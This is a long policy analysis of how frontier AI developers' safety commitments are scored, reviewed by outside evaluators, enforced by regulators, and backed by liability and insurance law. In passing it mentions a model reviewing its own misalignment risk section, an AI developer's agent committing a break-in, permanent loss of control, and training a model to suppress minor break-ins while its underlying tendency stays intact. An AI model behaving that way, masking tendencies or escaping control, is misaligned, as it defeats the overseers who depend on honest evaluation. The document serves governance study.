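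Both readings are partly right, but the evidence for the second is stronger for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones. Companies clearly do hold models back over cyberattacks and loss of control, though possibly not for long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with Beijing. On his view, holding a model back for six weeks makes almost no difference, though someone who thinks alignment is close to solved will find that generous.

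The companies do not claim that their own restraint is enough. Amodei wrote in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". On the same day, OpenAI called for shared standards so that progress could continue without putting more cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Both statements imply that each company expects to be less careful alone than under a common rule.

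January 2027 will be a better test than November was. If Anthropic's security and alignment work is unfinished when the six weeks end, and a rival has just released a better model than Claude, the company will have to decide whether to extend the delay even though its share price is no longer rising.

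## Whether the policies are kept, and who can enforce them

In January, Anthropic will itself decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training. A written policy restrains a reluctant company only if someone outside the company can discover a breach and impose consequences. Researchers score developers on what they publish, evaluators have begun to work inside Anthropic, and a few governments can fine a developer or take its models off the market.

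### Scores from published evidence

In 2023 and 2024, 16 technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models before release and protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

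The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent across three indicators. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

A company may score zero because its security is poor or only because it has not published details. The companies had promised to protect their weights but had not promised to publish how, and a detailed account would help a thief. Some of the signatories hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this and put much of the blame on the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor whether companies kept them. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what a company did.

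Developers of AI agents publish even less about safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined 30 leading agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them. The developers may have run such tests without publishing the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. Seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert could weight the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

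| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
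| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No company did better on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very capable AI under control, than on current harms. The reviewers graded against a fixed standard of what each danger requires, so a developer can work harder on loss of control than on bad medical advice and still be further from solving it. The grades therefore do not contradict the release decisions of 2026, when companies held models back over cyberattacks and loss of control but not over everyday harms.

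The three leading companies all got their best grades for information sharing, which accounts for ten of the 37 indicators. A company can therefore raise its overall grade considerably by publishing more, without making any model safer. Publishing more does help outsiders find problems, but the grade does not measure risk.

The reviewers also brought their own views to the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so their low grades may partly reflect missing information. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, even though their customers can add their own safety controls.

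These judgments matter less to the panel's charge that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are "moving goalposts" by weakening their pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new policy texts. It is much harder for outsiders to check whether a company follows its current policy.

### Who can say no inside a company

A company can break even a firm promise by accident. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against biological and chemical weapons that it had missed for eleven months, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, it raised its assessment of the risk from known weapons, but only to "low". The filters were off for 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

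Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, so the danger was probably smaller than one would assume from the number. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the gap. But a researcher who scored the company's published documents could not have found it, and the staff who were supposed to maintain the filters missed it for most of a year. A policy can fail in this way without anyone weighing safety against revenue.

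Some breaches are deliberate, so it matters who inside the company can refuse. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI's leaders should lose their power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also says that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without top executives' agreement, and that xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

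A safety committee that nobody could overrule might block useful products over remote dangers, but the executives who can overrule it are also responsible for revenue. A company could require them to explain every override to the board or to a regulator. This would be a small burden when they had good reasons, and it would make an unjustified override harder to hide.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the trust had not done so for the August report when it came out, and thinks it should at least do so for the next one. This power restrains the company only if the trustees are willing to use it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they saw no need for a review or were reluctant to intervene.

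Anthropic has also tried using its own model, Mythos 5, to check the draft section on misalignment. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section left out or misrepresented anything. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. It noted the model's conflict of interest, described the section as largely faithful and included three criticisms, which Anthropic published. A model can read far more internal messages than a human reviewer, but its assessment of whether models like itself are trustworthy is unreliable.

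Employees are often the first to know about a breach. California's SB 53 protects those who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Company rules can still discourage people from speaking. In its index, the Future of Life Institute rates Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the company. Z.ai and DeepSeek have not published a whistleblowing policy, according to the index.

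### Reviewers from outside

Outside reviewers can disagree with a company in public. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated version together in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated version anticipated. The review therefore seems to have improved the report, but this doesn't show that it changed what Anthropic did with the model.

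METR has also worked with OpenAI, assessing the risks of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. METR planned to assess whole companies regularly and combine the results into a picture of the industry (METR, 2025). Assessing whole companies makes sense when their most capable models may never be released.

The terms of a review affect how much readers can trust it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers can trust the review more because its terms were published with it, but if Anthropic had vetoed it, the public might never have known it existed.

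NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic greatly expanded METR's access, giving six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was redacted.

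Few other evaluators have such terms. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

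Evaluators' independence also depends on their financial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic admits that this is not ideal, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company would prefer money from a common pool or from government.

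The Gujarat trial, in which factories stopped choosing and paying their auditors, suggests that who hires the auditor matters. Accenture has many other clients, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's business. But it also earns money by helping companies adopt AI, and bad news about AI could hurt those sales.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations. But companies give it free use of their models and, more importantly, access that only they can grant. A reviewer that needs a company's invitation for its next assignment may hesitate to embarrass that company. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it has resisted this pressure so far, but Anthropic still chose METR, and a company with more to hide could choose a more lenient reviewer.

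### A threshold at a factor of two

METR's most thorough review examined whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible.

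METR spent about 11 weeks on the question, examining scores for unreleased models, records of computing use, staff surveys and other internal data, and interviewing around 15 key employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes passages saying that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate was a factor of two, but it would not have been surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3.

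METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. That is less than two, but the uncertainty was too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and readers of the public version could not know how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

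The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a reasonable objection to METR's estimate. He argues that Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which tends to produce a one-off jump in scores. Allowing for that, he gets a factor of about 1.4. Rodriguez reports this objection in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, along with a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says that the benchmark scores were the public part of METR's evidence but not the main part.

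METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic withheld from the public a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, under older terms that let the company redact anything non-public. Outsiders therefore cannot settle Ord's objection. Readers who trust METR should give its estimate considerable weight, but others have little to go on beyond the benchmark scores.

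Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown rivals how to speed up too, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is plausible, but it also shows how competition weakens oversight, since a company's case for hiding evidence from everyone gets stronger the more useful that evidence would be to a rival. Giving a government agency confidential access would avoid much of this conflict. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

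Soon afterwards, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it had now crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications. If that account is right, outside review may have helped to make a threshold decision public, although the company had already promised its own analysis. The consequences of the crossing are much less certain, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold are mostly goals and its promises to delay depend on its rivals. METR cannot make the company act, though it can publish its opinion that a threshold has been crossed.

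### What regulators can do

Regulators can impose penalties, which reviewers cannot. Three laws contain the main duties and fines for frontier developers.

| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, since August 2026 |
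| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | State attorney general, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | State attorney general, from January 2027 |

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could cost far more than a fine. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so they have hardly been tested.

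An early dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model's cyberattack capability as High, a level defined in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

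The Midas Project could not take the matter to court itself, because only the attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. The dispute also shows a weakness in any law that requires companies to follow policies they write themselves. Such a law gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because it is harder to prove that the company broke them. The Anthropic compliance framework that Nathan Calvin criticised may be an example. Legislators can correct this by setting minimum requirements, as the EU has tried to do, but they then have to decide what the safeguards should be.

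### Fines beside revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, the company takes in enough revenue to cover California's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes.

The cost of complying matters more than total revenue. Suppose obeying a rule would delay a model by six weeks, at the estimated cost of $0.9 billion given above. A company that cared only about money would obey if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeded $0.9 billion. A $1 million fine is too small even if the company is certain to pay it, and a prosecutor would have to prove 900 violations to match the cost of the delay.

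The European fine is much larger. If Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third quarter's, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the maximum fine, 3 percent of revenue, would be $1.5 billion. The company would then obey if it thought the chance of paying the maximum was above 60 percent. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so a fine alone would probably not be enough either, though it would easily exceed the cost of writing an honest report or paying for an evaluation.

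The maximum fine is also based on revenue in the previous financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current revenue. In 2026, the maximum for Anthropic would have been about $138 million, or 3 percent of its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

A company that breaks a law risks more than a fine. An official finding that it lied about its safeguards could drive away customers and recruits, and would help anyone who sued it. California's law also forces companies to report incidents that they might otherwise conceal. But these pressures work best for duties that place little burden on a company. None of the American fines is large enough to make a company give up a lead over its rivals.

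### A promise to the White House and an order from it

The White House Accord of September 2026 has no fines. Anthropic notes that signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and it presented its arrangement with METR partly as a way to keep that promise. The Accord may have encouraged some real oversight. But Anthropic had already made a similar commitment two weeks earlier, so it is hard to say how much signing the Accord added.

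The Accord is as voluntary as the commitments of 2023, but publishing each evaluator's name, access and terms would at least let outsiders see which companies were keeping their word.

Three months earlier, in June 2026, the US government had used much stronger powers when an export order took Anthropic's models offline. A government can issue an order like this without waiting for a company to break its own policy, and no fine in the table would have had such an immediate effect. But export controls are a crude way to manage a long list of risks. They exist to protect national security, and they give developers no standard for judging whether their safeguards against fraud, or even against loss of control, are good enough.

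A government can also use strong powers to push companies to be less cautious, as the Defense Department did in its dispute with Anthropic. Companies that expect this have less reason to trust a government with more power, unless a law defines when it may use that power and lets a court review the decision.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of self-interest

Amodei's proposals would give regulators statutory power to block a model. They could act before a violation, rather than waiting for one and then seeking a fine that the company could easily afford. The delay would hurt the developer however small the fine. Much would depend on whether the agency had staff who could judge a company's evidence, because an agency that had to borrow its experts from developers would repeat the aviation regulator's mistake with Boeing.

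Lotz reports that Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules. Some politicians in Washington instead want a federal law that overrides state laws. If that federal law were weak, developers could have fewer duties than they have now.

Critics suspect that large developers want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53, and that it would gain nothing by harming start-ups because they are among its most important customers. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

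The reply is convincing about start-ups but less so about a rival just above the limit. If complying with a law cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent at its third-quarter pace. A licensing system that could block models would probably cost developers much more than SB 53, and the companies already at the frontier would have the most experience dealing with it.

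Rules can also favour one kind of business over another. A requirement to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model is manageable for a developer that keeps its weights private, but nearly impossible for one that publishes them. Mistral, which publishes its weights, told Axios that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Mistral clearly has a commercial interest in this view, as Anthropic does in the opposite one. Whether such a requirement is unfair depends on how dangerous the model is, since being unable to recall a model is a real hazard if it can help someone make a weapon.

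A limit on how far AI may improve its successors would also restrain Anthropic. METR's findings suggest that the company gains a great deal from using AI in its own research, so the limit could hold it back more than a rival that automates less. But a common speed limit also tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Neither point establishes Amodei's motives, and a rule can serve both its author and the public. Lawmakers can better judge a proposal by asking who would have to comply, what compliance would cost companies of different sizes, and whether a regulator could enforce it against the company that proposed it.

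## Which risks lawsuits can and cannot reach

California can fine a developer at most $1 million each time it breaks its own safety framework, however much harm follows, but a civil court can order the company to pay for the harm itself. Much of tort law, which lets people sue for harm, applies to AI developers without any new statute. California's legislature tried to extend it in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm caused by their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill (Schwarcz and Wolff, *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, 2025). SB 53, which he signed a year later, limits penalties instead of assigning liability (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers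 May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, so victims rely mostly on older rules.

### How the threat of a lawsuit prevents harm

A lawsuit compensates a victim afterwards, but the prospect of one can change what a company does beforehand. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the theory. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The accident would cause a loss L. Society does best when the company minimises

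x + p(x) × L,

which means spending more on care for as long as an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. If the company has to pay L after an accident, this sum is also its own expected cost, so it chooses the right level of care out of self-interest. No regulator has to work out which safeguards it needs.

The argument fails if the company owns less than L. A defendant with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. Such a defendant, which lawyers call judgment-proof, takes too little care and may start activities it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm.

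How much a company underspends on safety because it can't pay full damages depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays whenever its activity causes harm, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a company with $30 million faces a 10 percent chance of a $100 million accident, and a $2 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would save the company only $1.5 million (5 percent of $30 million), so the company wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts regard the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would remove the company's entire expected payment of $3 million, so the company would buy it. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence for this reason.

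But negligence is hard to prove against an AI developer. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that a plaintiff would have to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the model does not count. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that courts also tend to judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If developers lower their safeguards together, as their competitor clauses permit, they may lower the legal standard too.

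### What a company can expect to pay

For a risk that might lead to a lawsuit,

expected liability = chance of harm × chance that a court holds the company liable × damages, up to the most the company can pay.

In an example with invented figures, a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the harm occurs, there is a 4 percent chance that a court would hold the developer liable, and victims could collect at most $50 billion. The developer's expected liability is therefore 0.01 × 0.04 × $50 billion, or $20 million, which is 0.2 percent of the expected harm. At that share, the company in the earlier two-risk example did nothing about the larger danger.

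The share is so small because the company has only a 4 percent chance of having to pay damages, and could then pay only 5 percent of them. Even if victims were certain to win, it would bear just 5 percent of the harm. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan criticize scholars for treating defendants who escape liability and defendants who cannot pay as the same problem. The two problems need different remedies. Multiplying damages by 25 would make up for a 4 percent chance of losing in court, but it would have no effect on a company that would already lose everything it owns.

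The limit on payment also removes the incentive to make a disaster smaller. In the example, reducing the possible harm from $1 trillion to $100 billion would save the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a system that kills a million people. The company still has some reason to make the disaster less likely, because it wants to avoid bankruptcy.

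How far this applies to frontier developers depends on the size of the harm. Trout considers whether they could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, while several start-ups probably could not. He was less sure about Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments by June 2026, so it could now pay too. If all of that money were available to victims, the share in the example would rise from 0.2 to about 0.5 percent. But Anthropic also owes money for computing, and its shares would probably be worth far less after a catastrophe, so its market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect.

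Trout concludes that the race for market share, overconfident founders and the cost of safety research that rivals can copy distort developers' incentives more than inability to pay does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. His argument is persuasive for a $20 billion accident, but not for a trillion-dollar one, which no developer could pay for.

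### What a victim has to show

Ability to pay matters only if somebody sues and wins. A person has to know that she was harmed, and someone who received slightly worse medical advice may not realize it. She also needs an injury for which courts award damages. They do so for a death or a stolen work, but generally not for a job lost to a cheaper competitor.

A person who sues a developer also has to prove that the developer caused the injury. This is hardest when a criminal used the model, because the criminal also chose to act. If several models could have given the same help, each developer can argue that its own model made no difference.

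Finally, the harm has to appear soon enough to matter to the people making the decisions. Trout describes how asbestos exposures in the 1950s and 1960s led to lawsuits decades later. Managers who expect to leave within a few years have little reason to spend money preventing such claims, and the company may no longer exist when the claims are filed.

The table applies these conditions to eleven risks. The entries are rough judgments about typical cases under US law. "Litigated" means people already sue developers over the risk. "Possible" means a victim could have a claim but would often struggle to prove it or to collect.

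| Risk | Known victim | Injury courts compensate | Provable cause | Company can pay | Appears soon | Reach of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | Yes | Yes | Often | Usually | Yes | Litigated |
| Defamation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Litigated |
| Loss of privacy | Often | Disputed | Sometimes | Usually | Varies | Litigated |
| Self-harm after chatbot use | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Litigated |
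| Bad medical advice | Sometimes | Yes | Hard | Yes | Usually | Possible |
| Fraud by a customer | Yes | Yes | Hard | Usually | Yes | Possible |
| Break-in by a developer's own agent | Yes | Yes | Often | Usually | Yes | Possible |
| Biological attack with a model's help | Yes | Yes | Hard | Not if large | Usually | Possible for small attacks |
| Permanent loss of control | Everyone | Perhaps no court left | Unclear | No | Unclear | Out of reach |
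| Job loss | Often | Generally no | Hard | Not in full | Gradually | Out of reach |
| Erosion of shared knowledge | No | No | Hardly ever | Unclear | Gradually | Out of reach |

The risks that lead to lawsuits mostly involve alleged harm by a developer to a named person's work, reputation or life. The cumulative number of US lawsuits related to generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The growth started from a small base, and the figures come from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance.

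Lawsuits add the most pressure when the victim is not a customer, because competition may already give a company a reason to protect its customers. Trout's review of economic research concludes that liability therefore tends to matter less for harm to customers than for harm to strangers. An author whose book a developer used for training without permission has no subscription to cancel, so suing may be her only way to put pressure on the company.

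A break-in by a developer's own agent is probably the easiest case for a plaintiff to win. The developer chose to run the agent and may have a record of what it did, and no outside criminal shares the blame. A victim of a customer's fraud will usually find it simpler to blame the fraudster, even if the developer could have stopped him more cheaply. Courts may therefore press developers harder to control their agents than to control their customers.

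Bigger damages would not help with the risks that lawsuits cannot reach. Trout gives the example of the decline of American newsrooms. Online advertising, new business models and social media algorithms all contributed, so nobody can say who should sue whom for what. Lawsuits cannot reach racing between developers either, because courts can at best punish individual accidents that happen during a race. A developer that releases a more capable model may push its rivals to hurry, but a writer for the Institute for Law & AI thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold that developer responsible for the harm that follows.

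### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and the damages from even a smaller catastrophe could exceed what any company or insurer can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay before such a catastrophe happens. He starts with strict liability, under which plaintiffs would not have to prove negligence. US courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, and he argues that they could treat training and deploying unpredictable AI systems the same way.

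He would then add punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If a model caused a harm the developer could pay for and nearly caused a much worse one, the court would also charge the developer for the worse harm it had risked.

Suppose the catastrophe has an expected harm of $10 billion, as above, and the same weakness has a 50 percent chance of causing a smaller incident first. If victims are sure to win, a punitive award of $20 billion after the smaller incident makes the developer expect to pay the full $10 billion. A company with $50 billion can pay that award. If the chance of a smaller incident is 10 percent, the award has to be $100 billion, twice what the company owns. Weil's proposal therefore works best for dangers that are likely to cause smaller incidents first, and he concedes that it would work poorly where companies expect such incidents to be rare.

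A company could also prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe, for example by training a model not to attempt minor break-ins while leaving the underlying tendency intact. To address this, Weil would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm also reduces the large one. A court would need good evidence of how the two are connected, and *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* calls on researchers to help supply it. Researchers currently disagree about loss of control, so both sides in a trial would probably find credible experts.

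The legal obstacles are large too. US courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to allow this. A statute could also set the rule in advance, whereas a court has to wait for a case. Companies cannot respond to a penalty they don't expect, and AI is developing so fast that a rule that emerged from years of appeals might come too late.

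### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to insure themselves. A developer would then pay a premium every year for an accident that may never happen, and the insurer, which would have to pay if it did, would have reason to examine the developer's safeguards. But insurance covers only what the developer might owe. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, criticises the draft report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs, and warns that insurance probably will not work without liability.

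Shavell shows how an insurance mandate could backfire. In his example, an electric utility with $200 million must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can see how well the utility trains its operators, it can offer a lower premium for better training, so the utility trains them well. If the insurer cannot see this, the utility has little financial reason to train them well, because the insurer will pay for an accident regardless. Without insurance, the utility would at least have had its own $200 million at stake.

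His alternatives also have drawbacks. A minimum asset requirement would shut out some small companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that mandatory insurance can also exclude companies with few assets. In AI, either rule would favour the companies already at the frontier. Criminal penalties can deter people who have too little money for damages to deter them, but they are costly to impose.

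Trout examines which kind of insurance mandate might work for AI. He works for an AI insurance start-up, which gives him an interest in the answer, though he says the company did not fund the research. He argues that a broad mandate with low coverage limits would achieve little. Insurers would compete on price and exclude catastrophes from their policies, while the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries that exist only to cover their parent company.

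He prefers an insurance mandate that applies only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. It would require at least $2 billion of cover and bar companies from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, and they could share the cost of safety research. If they failed to form one, the government could make insurance companies jointly cover the developers.

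Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for one day in the third quarter of 2026. The policy would cover only 0.2 percent of a trillion-dollar disaster, so most of its benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions, such as required security measures.

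Insurers are currently excluding AI-related damage from corporate policies, and CSIS reports that US state regulators approved more than 80 percent of their requests to do so. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, and specialist AI policies cover at most $25 to $50 million. This shows that a mandate alone would not create the cover. Trout's plan is still possible, since he expects the market to fail above about $500 million and wants the government to step in.

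Experts disagree about what cyber insurance has achieved. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication, in which users confirm a login in a second way, a common safeguard. Schwarcz and Wolff are more sceptical, and CSIS says cyber insurers never built the means to verify their clients' security. AI insurers would have the same difficulty with more complicated products. They could at least charge companies more for running models on a larger scale, which Trout thinks would discourage reckless expansion even if it did not reward particular safeguards.

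AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising the money from investors through catastrophe bonds. The developer would pay investors a regular return for bearing the risk, and a separate legal entity would hold their money as collateral, so it would still be available if the developer went bankrupt. The bond terms would have to define in advance which events count as a catastrophe, which is easier for an earthquake of a given strength than for a model that has escaped control.

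### Whether litigation counts as managing a risk

The prospect of being sued can reduce risk by giving a company a financial reason to add safeguards. Paying for an injury afterwards does not itself reduce the risk that led to it. The deterrent should be strongest for harms that keep recurring, because after the first few claims the developer can estimate what the next thousand would cost and compare that with the price of a fix. Any resulting safeguard still comes too late for the first victims, who receive only compensation, and after a single irreversible catastrophe there are no later victims to protect.

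Other developers learn less from a lawsuit that ends in a private settlement. If the terms are secret, they do not find out what the claim cost the company that settled. A settlement also avoids a ruling on what reasonable care requires, so developers are left guessing about the standard. A cautious developer then has no judgment to cite when its executives ask why it is spending more than a competitor.

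Lawsuits may leave a company knowing less about its own risks. Trout points out that a company can reduce its liability without reducing harm, for instance by destroying records of its negligence, and that insurers sometimes help clients with legal manoeuvres instead of safety. A developer could also avoid creating incriminating records by not testing for a risk. A memo warning that a model encourages self-harm could help staff fix the model, but it could also help a plaintiff prove recklessness, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody write it. This would harm the internal reporting that risk reports and outside reviewers depend on.

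Strict liability would reduce a developer's incentive to hide what it knew, because it would have to pay for harm whether or not it knew of the risk. Some of that incentive would remain as long as punitive damages depend on recklessness. A legal duty to run specified tests and report the results would help more, because a developer could no longer protect itself by not looking for risks.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He was answering van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. His argument is strongest for copyright and defamation, where victims can sue and developers can pay. For biological attacks and permanent loss of control, his proposal works only if new legislation is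 passed and near misses occur, so regulators would have to act before anyone had a case to bring.

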